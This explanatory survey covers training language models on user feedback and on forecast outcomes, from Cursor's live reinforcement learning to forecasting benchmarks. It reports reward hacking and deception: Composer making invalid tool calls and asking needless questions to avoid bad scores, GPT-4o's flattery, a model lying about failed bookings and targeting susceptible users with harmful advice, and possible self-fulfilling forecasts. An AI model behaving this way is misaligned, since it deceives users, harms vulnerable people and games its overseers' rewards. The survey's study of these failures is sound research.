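When a programmer accepts, rewrites or deletes a line of code suggested by a model, that choice is evidence of how good the suggestion was. Developers can record such behaviour while people use a model, turn it into scores and train on those scores. The table lists the main signals, starting with the one furthest from the outcome that matters.

| Signal | What it measures most directly | How it can mislead |
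|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumbs-up | How the user felt about an answer | People may approve of flattery |
| Follow-up message | Whether the user noticed a problem | Polite people thank a model that failed |
| Accepted suggestion | Whether it looked good enough to use | Some faults appear only later |
| Work still in use later | Whether it survived further work | Perhaps nobody has checked it |

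### Ratings and engagement

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's AI assistant partly on the heart emojis that users attach to its answers. They taught a small model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, then added this prediction to a reward that already scored helpfulness and safety.

An A/B test compared three versions of the assistant, with users assigned to them at random. Giving the heart prediction a small weight in the reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. But helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases. The assistant's tone became more bubbly, and too much training on hearts produced needless endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so the model had probably learned to invite one.

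Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) were more cautious with user signals when they trained Meta's chat characters in *CharacterFlywheel*. Their main reward came from paid annotators' preferences, because user behaviour data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They used predictions of only two signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue within ten minutes, and only to select training examples. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement.

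More engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users benefit. A person may continue a conversation because the last answer was interesting or because it was wrong. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that real feedback reduces reward hacking because it directly reflects what users prefer. Training on this feedback increased watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for a learned reward model. But people can spend as long on a video they regret watching as on one they value.

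### What users write next

A follow-up message can show what was wrong with an answer. In one example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a yes or no and gets "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

Their method puts this reply into the model's prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. The advantage of a token is:

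log(probability with the reply / probability without the reply)

If the reply lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.20 to 0.05, the word's advantage is log(0.25) ≈ −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. An unrelated reply hardly changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations from a collection selected because it contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of instruction following. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B's two gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and its score on the difficult prompts fell by 0.6.

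The user supplies the evidence in this method, but the model still has to interpret it. If a user wrongly objects to a correct answer and the model defers to them, training will make the correct answer less likely.

Some work on learning from deployment hasn't involved users. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model writes notes on its experience and then trains to act as if it had those notes in its prompt. The experiments used only two text-based puzzle games.

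### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two systems that learn from live use. The results for both are self-reported. The earlier one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

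0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30, but rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

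### A new version every five hours

Cursor later used a similar approach for Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. Live training avoids having to simulate the person. Each cycle takes about five hours:

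1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version.
2. It turns their responses into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version for serious declines in performance, and releases it if the results are good.

The short cycle matters because the standard update assumes that the answers came from the model being updated. Suppose users dislike a version that writes too many comments in its code. The first update makes comments rarer. If Cursor kept training on the old data, later updates would push in the same direction, even after the model had begun to write too few. Data from that newer model would show that users wanted more. Tab's cycle was even shorter, at one and a half to two hours.

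Cursor reported three changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These figures suggest a modest improvement, but Cursor gave no sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error. If users had originally kept 80% of edits, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise this to about 82%. The shorter delay could explain some of the fall in complaints. These measures also resemble the behaviour Cursor rewards, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test of the code would be.

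### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

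In the second case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking more of them, and the share of responses that contained edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

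Both tricks worked because Composer had a safe alternative to a risky attempt. Tab's reward also gives the model a safe alternative, which is to show nothing. Cursor wants Tab to do this when a suggestion would probably distract the user, but an agent asked to fix a bug shouldn't be able to get a higher reward by avoiding the job.

### Code that users leave in place

A programmer can accept a code suggestion with one key press and may rewrite it a minute later. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code that programmers eventually left in place, rather than on accepted suggestions.

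Their system records the text before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. It then tracks the text between these two blocks until the programmer moves to another file or changes either block. A language model cuts the resulting text to the length of a single suggestion, and other checks remove unsuitable examples. The text that remains is treated as the correct answer. This gives the model an answer to imitate, whereas a rejection shows only that a suggestion was unwelcome.

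Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. In a separate release to users outside Tencent Cloud, it was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for a model trained without this data. Tab shows that a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, although Dong, Liang and colleagues call acceptance impossible to game. The rise in the model's share of all code, from 35.2% to 38.3%, is a better sign of success.

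Code that programmers keep can still be bad. Dong, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that programmers sometimes leave a quick workaround instead of a good solution. A programmer may also accept a faulty suggestion without noticing. The system would then treat the model's own mistake as the correct answer.

### When approval rewards flattery and deception

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

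OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. An A/B test based on approval has the same weakness as a reward based on approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

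Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced more extreme behaviour in experiments with simulated users, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings in several kinds of conversation. In one, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

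In another kind of conversation, users asked for support with personal problems. Some of them approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and treated almost everyone else appropriately.

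An average can easily hide such behaviour. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users are susceptible to manipulation, and it raises their approval rate from 40% to 90%. The 10 extra approvals raise overall approval by one percentage point, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

Williams and colleagues added safety data to the training to prevent the harm, but this had little effect, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some cases. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

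These experiments don't show how often real users would reward manipulation, because the researchers instructed language models to give exploitable feedback. Later evidence from real users supports the general concern. Han, Chen and colleagues saw reward hacking in the form of needless goodbyes, and the flattery from OpenAI's GPT-4o was more serious. Neither group reported that a model had learned to single out susceptible users, but such targeting would barely show up in average approval.

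### When a model improves on feedback and when it decays

Most studies of user feedback cover only a few rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models for up to a year of simulated use. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most experiments used a 600-million-parameter model in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the users knew whether a purchase was right.

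The table shows average scores out of 100 after 14 days in the first experiment. The model started at about 13.

| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model | 27.0 |
| The model, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The models that judged their own work improved quickly, then lost most of their gains. In a longer experiment, models that judged themselves with the help of the user's words had fallen to an average score of 5 after a year, while a model trained on true outcomes scored 61.

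Kongsilp then used a separate model with fixed weights to score users' reactions. One version of this scorer scored polite disappointment as success. In one case, it gave its highest score when a shopper thanked the model for trying and left without buying anything. Three of the five models trained with this version collapsed after the first night.

An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. This cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. After two weeks, four of five models scored 53–60, close to the result with true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had fallen to 9–22, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, and Kongsilp couldn't establish why the scores fell.

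WebShop tests a narrow skill. The untrained model bought something in 19% of tasks. Training on true outcomes raised this to 99%, but the purchases were no better. The models were mostly learning to finish the task, so the results may not apply to subtler skills or larger models.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to game its reward, but argue that gaming is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users will object because they are trying to get something done. If the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

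That condition is the weak point, because users can judge only what they can see. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark where the customer sees the conversation but not the database that records whether the agent did the job. Before training on this feedback, Kongsilp measured how often the improved reader took a customer's final words as approval.

| Task | Approval after a success | Approval after a failure | J |
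|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50% | 6% | 0.44 |
| Airline | 6% | 30% | −0.24 |

J, the difference between the two rates, is negative for the airline tasks, so a customer's approval was evidence that the agent had failed. Some of these tasks required the agent to refuse a request, which may explain why customers approved less often when it succeeded.

Once training began, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. The reader had usually understood the customers correctly, but the customers were wrong about what the agent had done. In 30 days, the score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 25% to 2% on airline tasks. When the same model was trained on true outcomes instead, its score on those tasks rose from 28% to 35%. There were only three runs of each kind. Training on true outcomes also lowered the score across all tasks. This may be because about three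 quarters of the successes the model learned from were airline tasks, but Kongsilp didn't test this explanation.

Cursor's argument therefore holds best for failures that users notice quickly, such as code that won't run. It is much weaker for a security flaw that nobody notices for months, because the faulty edit would stay in the code and count as a success. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. But a longer task also involves more work that the user never inspects.

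Some problems are visible only in data from many users. Someone who gets an unnecessary question from Composer can't tell that it is asking everyone more questions. Cursor found that problem by monitoring the rate of edits. User feedback helped OpenAI recognise GPT-4o's flattery after release, but ratings had helped cause it.

### Waiting for a better outcome

Later events can reveal failures that users missed. A customer may return a product, or a traveller may arrive at the airport and find they have no booking. Kongsilp suggests learning from such actions because politeness doesn't soften them the way it softens words.

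Later outcomes are harder to connect to a particular answer. Han, Chen and colleagues measured whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. By then, a user may have read hundreds of answers, and any of them could have affected the decision to stay. Dong, Liang and colleagues expect the same problem with software projects that last for weeks.

Waiting for outcomes also conflicts with the need for fresh data. A model updated every five hours would go through about 67 versions in 14 days, so an outcome measured after 14 days would come from a version that had since been replaced. It could still show that the quick signals had been rewarding the wrong behaviour, even if it arrived too late to guide each update.

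### Selection, confounding and consent

The users who give feedback aren't typical. Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant, mostly in areas such as emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. Follow-up messages have a similar bias. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 of their 20,000 selected conversations because the user never replied. Some of those users may have got what they needed and others given up.

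User signals can also reflect causes other than answer quality. Han, Chen and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to keep using the assistant. The researchers controlled for first-day usage, but people who already liked chatbots might both give more hearts and return more often.

This kind of confounding also affects training. Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but a live user usually sees just one answer. A bad score may then reflect an impossible request or the user's bad mood rather than a bad answer. A/B tests solve this problem for whole versions of a model, because random assignment balances such differences between versions, but they don't show which answers caused the result.

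Some users may try to influence the training. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that if a model keeps adapting to a user, that user could steer it toward unsafe behaviour, and that their method can't distinguish harmful from useful feedback. They call for transparency, consent and oversight when developers collect conversations for training. Coding sessions raise a further problem because they may contain an employer's secrets as well as personal data.

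Agreeing to share data is also different from agreeing to test an unproven model. Williams and colleagues used simulated users partly because repeatedly exposing real people to such models could be unethical. In live training, ordinary users are the first to encounter a new form of reward hacking. Training on a person's own device, the setting that Kongsilp studied, would keep their conversations private, but nobody might notice if the model began to decay.

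## Forecasts checked by later events

Suppose a model predicts in March that a central bank will cut interest rates in June. Nobody knows the right answer in March, including the developers who train the model, but once the bank announces its decision in June, anyone can score the prediction. Forecasting is unusual among partial checks because the answer isn't in any existing text when the model makes its prediction, but is easy to look up later and stays reliable even if the model becomes a better forecaster than its trainers. However, the answer arrives late, and a single outcome is very little evidence of how good a forecast was.

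### Scoring a probability

Few events are certain, so a good forecast is a probability. The usual measure of its quality is the Brier score, where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Training can use the negative of this score as the reward.

A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the event's true chance, q. The event happens with probability q, which gives a score of (1 − p)², and otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore:

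q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. A reward based only on being on the right side of 50% isn't strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% would get the same reward.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. If an event happens, lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that strictly proper rules have the same ideal answer but can produce different training signals from a limited number of samples.

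### How little one outcome reveals

If an event's true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.22. On any single question, chance hides this difference. The better forecast wins by 0.07 if the event happens and loses by 0.13 if it doesn't. Its average lead is 0.01, but the standard deviation of that lead is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092. For the average lead to reach two standard errors, the number of independent questions must be:

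n = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340

Detecting an error half as large, a forecast of 0.65, takes four times as many.

Real forecasting questions are rarely independent. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked in 2024 to forecast American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who won the presidential election. A model that assumed one winner would have had about an even chance of an excellent score, and could have beaten a model that gave honest probabilities. Training on such questions could reward the same lucky assumption hundreds of times.

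The recorded outcomes also contain some errors. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool determined the answers, and they note that the betting site Polymarket has settled some questions wrongly.

### Backtesting and its leaks

Backtesting lets developers score forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. They pick a past date, give the model only information from before that date, and ask about events that have happened since.

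Backtesting also prevents the model from influencing the outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn about self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a widely read forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on it. A model trained on live outcomes could earn reward by causing the events it predicts.

The difficulty is hiding the future completely. Paleka and colleagues describe several leaks:

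- **Memory:** The model may know about events after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when a prompt moved the cutoff to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Biden and Xi that month. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a possible visit.
- **Search:** Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using newer knowledge. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, though the date became politically important only in 2021.
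- **Choice of questions:** In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is answering in 2025, and that the question already has an answer, can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

The wording of a question can also leak the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions from news articles, and over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Leaks inflate test scores, and in training they also reward a model for spotting hints or remembering outcomes, which doesn't help it forecast events that haven't happened. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse.

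Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leak as pulling the forecast part of the way toward the outcome. Suppose that, without a leak, a model would forecast 0.6 for an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to 1, it becomes 0.8 and the score improves to 0.04. That is 75% of the improvement the model would get from knowing the outcome.

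The standard test for whether answers leaked into a model's training data compares its scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this comparison can't separate memory from legitimate knowledge of recent conditions. They tested five leading models only on events at least 30 days after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. Better tests look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers.

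The safest approach is to use only events that happened after the release of the model's weights, and archives with reliable dates. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites, and Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave some models a tool for reading Wikipedia revisions. But this approach leaves only events between the model's release and the present, so the supply starts again from zero with each new base model.

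Training can create another leak, because a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, therefore showed their model each question once, in date order. Paleka and colleagues object that this teaches only short-range forecasting, because the model always knows what happened just before. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and training in random order.

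### Collapse into extreme forecasts

A strictly proper reward doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, because the training algorithm can distort it. Suppose an event's true chance is 0.7 and the model makes two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. The 0.8 forecast scores better by 0.05 if the event happens, and the 0.7 forecast scores better by 0.15 if it doesn't. On average 0.7 scores better, because 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 is more than 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035.

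The standard training algorithm then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the difference in size. The better forecast always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. Since 0.8 is the better forecast 70% of the time, training moves the model toward it. The same process then moves the model from 0.8 to 0.9, and so on toward certainty.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this on simulated questions with known chances. The standard algorithm pushed forecasts to the highest allowed value when the true chance was above 50%, and to the lowest when it was below. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether disabling or otherwise disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and how often the events happen, was 0.29 with the standard algorithm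 and 0.04 without the division. For example, a forecast of 80% for events that happen 60% of the time has a gap of 0.2. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

In Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' experiments, the standard algorithm put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. Some extreme forecasts may have been justified, since the answers to some questions are nearly certain. Removing the division also caused the model to sometimes switch between English and Chinese or write gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such output, and in a larger run with these safeguards, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. The forecasting models described below were all trained without the division.

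### What training on outcomes has achieved

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 generated by a program. The prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. The reward was the negative Brier score.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,120 generated questions. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news to determine the answers. They tested the trained Qwen3 model on 500 more generated questions and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The table shows Brier scores from both studies.

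| Test questions | Untrained model | Trained model | Larger model | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (1,265) | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.151 |
| Metaculus (293) | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | – |
| Generated (500) | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) | – |

On Polymarket questions, the trained model beat o1 but was well behind the market. Its score combines seven forecasts per question, which may account for some of its lead over o1. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the model made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. The model's forecasts may therefore have contained some information that the market prices did not, even though they were worse overall.

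On the Metaculus questions, the Brier score improved by 27% and calibration error fell by about half, from 0.218 to 0.104. But the untrained model had a lot of room for easy improvement, since its Brier score of 0.247 was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. On the generated questions, the gain was 19%. Some answers could have been in Qwen3's training data, because the test forecasts began in February 2025, the model's weights came out in April, and Chandak and colleagues note that it has no official cutoff date. The untrained model's poor score suggests that it had memorized few of the answers, though training might have made memorized answers easier to use.

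The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. All four work for Lightning Rod Labs, which calls Future-as-Label its "core proprietary methodology". Three of the five researchers in the Polymarket study worked there too.

Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on questions with short written answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. From about 248,000 news articles, their system generated 745,000 questions and kept 52,000. The model gives an answer and a probability p that it is right. Its reward is:

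- 1 + [1 − (1 − p)²] if the answer is right
- −p² if the answer is wrong

The initial 1 is a bonus for being right. Without it, a best guess with a 10% chance of being right would earn only 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 a model would get for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained without the bonus answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions, while one trained with it did so for 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on p, so the model still does best by reporting its true confidence. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model.

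In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to find its own evidence. Their system, AlphaBet, searches a dated news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before it forecasts. It forecasts the same event on several dates, so one outcome can be used to score several forecasts. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events and tested it on events from March to May 2026. The Brier scores below add up the errors for every possible answer, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

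| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, OpenForecaster's method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet with one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet with several dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 0.497 |

AlphaBet nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo but did worse than the human crowd, which typically gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as AlphaBet did. A model trained with OpenForecaster's method did worse on Forecast-Dojo than the untrained model, perhaps because the method trains on evidence that the developer supplies. The trained model also made fewer searches and other tool calls.

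None of these studies trained the model that wrote the questions. R-Zero rewards its proposer for questions that split the solver's answers evenly. In forecasting, that reward could favour events as unpredictable as a coin toss, which the solver could not learn to predict, so a self-generated curriculum would need a different reward for the proposer.

### Does forecasting skill carry over to other judgments?

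The best evidence that forecasting training transfers to other tasks concerns calibration. After training on news questions, OpenForecaster was also better calibrated on SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (science) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning). A well-calibrated model can decline to answer when its confidence is low, which would reduce hallucinations.

There is less evidence that models learn to judge events better in general. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on questions with written answers didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so improvement doesn't always transfer even between two kinds of forecasting question. OpenForecaster's predictions for events up to 2028 contradicted one another less often, but consistent predictions can still be wrong.

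Ye and colleagues tested AlphaBet's search skills separately from its ability to turn evidence into probabilities. When several models read articles found by AlphaBet, their Brier scores were only 0.011 to 0.016 better than when they read articles found by the untrained model. When both versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained version was about 0.06 better. It was also 0.035 better with no articles. Much of what it learned may therefore be general habits, such as avoiding overconfidence.

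Training also changes how models reason. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), a model's score for using explicit forecasting models in its reasoning rose from 0.25 to 0.96 after training. This change could help with other decisions, but reasoning that looks more methodical isn't necessarily better.

Harder tests would use real money or expert tournaments. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody has yet tested whether the gains from training on news questions transfer to either. Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, says in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* that the most successful tournament systems so far have combined ordinary language models with special tools for gathering information.

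### Claims about what would have happened

Many important judgments compare two possible futures, only one of which will happen. Suppose two models both forecast a 70% chance that unemployment will fall if a government cuts taxes. Without the tax cut, the first model's forecast is still 70%, but the second's is 40%. Only the second model predicts that the tax cut would help. But if the government cuts taxes, both models get the same score whatever happens to unemployment.

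Even with many cases, checking forecasts against outcomes only tests whether a model can predict what tends to follow a policy, which can differ from what the policy causes. Suppose unemployment fell in 40% of the countries that cut taxes and in 60% of those that didn't. A model that forecast a fall with those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but the tax cuts may still have reduced unemployment if governments made them mainly during recessions.

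Lee and colleagues suggest generating counterfactual events as extra training data. Forecasts about these events can't be checked against later events, so a model or a person would have to supply the answers.

Experiments can check some causal claims. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene data, researchers had chosen which genes to disturb, so the forecasts were about the effects of an intervention. A government could similarly offer a training scheme to a random half of applicants, compare employment in the two groups a year later, and check a model's forecast of the difference against the result. Researchers cannot run such an experiment on a country's decision to go to war or leave a currency union.

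## Cost, delay and learned stand-ins for expensive checks

A randomised trial of a job-training scheme could reliably score a model's forecast, but it would take a year to do so. Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of scores, preferably within seconds. How much a model can practise against a partial check therefore depends on the check's price and speed as well as its accuracy. In the table, "est." marks rough estimates.

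| Check | Price | Time to a result | Checks per day | Main error | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web search | $0.19 per answer with SAFE | 5 seconds to 2 minutes | 17,000 for one checker (est.) | Missing or false pages | Claims that people have written about |
| Answer key from a document | Under $0.001 (est.) | Under a second (est.) | Millions (est.) | Wrong key | Questions with short answers |
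| Simple physics simulation | Under $0.01 (est.) | Seconds (est.) | Over 10,000 per processor (est.) | Missing physics, exploitable faults | Systems with known equations |
| Simulated business | $5–50 per run (est.) | 5–10 hours | 2–5 per simulator (est.) | Wrong assumptions about people | Trading and management decisions |
| Automated laboratory | $0.10 in ingredients (est.) | About a day | About 200 | Noise, misread instruments | Things the laboratory can make and measure |
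| User behaviour | Close to zero (est.) | Seconds to weeks | Up to hundreds of millions | Faults that users can't see | Work that people already give the model |
| Live forecast | Under $0.10 (est.) | Days to years | Limited by the number of events | Chance | Events with a public outcome |

The price of a simulated business assumes the 25 million tokens of a Vending-Bench run, at $0.20 to $2 per million. The laboratory price comes from the Ginkgo study, in which a litre of GPT-5's cheapest mixture cost $1,283. At that rate, a 20-microlitre reaction costs about 2.6 cents and the usual four copies cost about 10 cents. This leaves out plates, pipette tips, machines and staff. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in automated laboratories, but they don't give a total for the campaign.

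A cheap check can be slow. The ingredients for a laboratory test cost less than a SAFE check, but the result takes about 14,000 times as long as the fastest search-based score. Looking up the outcome of a forecast costs almost nothing, but spending more doesn't make the outcome arrive sooner. Wei wants a check to take a few seconds, which usually rules out the checks in the last four rows.

Human work can also slow a check down. In the catalyst study that Möller and colleagues cite, the people who outperformed an AI agent spent 34.7 hours planning and interpreting their 160 experiments. The agent spent about one hour and ran its experiments at twice the rate.

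### How long a laboratory would take to score a training run

SPICE, the self-play method that draws its questions from documents, shows how many scores a training run can use. Liu and colleagues trained for 640 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight answers per question:

128 × 8 × 640 = 655,360 answers

This is a minimum, because the system also scores answers to candidate questions that it then leaves out of the solver's training. The published algorithm allows up to eight candidates per document, so the total could reach 5.2 million answers.

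The Ginkgo laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, or 72,000 a year. At that rate, 655,360 tests would take about nine years.

That figure overstates the gap, partly because laboratories can work in parallel and speed up. Ginkgo tested about 15,000 mixtures in two months during its last three rounds, and at that rate the nine years would shrink to about seven. Ten laboratories working at the original average rate would need 11 months.

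Extra laboratories don't shorten the wait for each result. If every training step has to use results from the current model, 640 steps with a 20-hour reaction take at least 533 days. One step's 1,024 mixtures would fill 14 plates, and Ginkgo averaged about three plates a day, so four or five such laboratories could keep up with one step a day, and adding more wouldn't speed up training. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, 640 updates would take 133 days, and with forecasts that resolve after a month, they would take 53 years.

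A developer could take fewer, larger steps. With ten times as many mixtures per step, 64 steps would take at least 53 days, but this would require more than 40 laboratories. Training could also continue on older results while waiting for new ones, at the risk of correcting behaviour the model no longer shows.

A laboratory measurement can also give more information than one of SPICE's right-or-wrong scores. SPICE's solver learns nothing from eight wrong answers, because they all get the same score. Eight poor protein mixtures will usually produce different amounts of protein, so training can still favour the better ones if the differences are larger than the noise.

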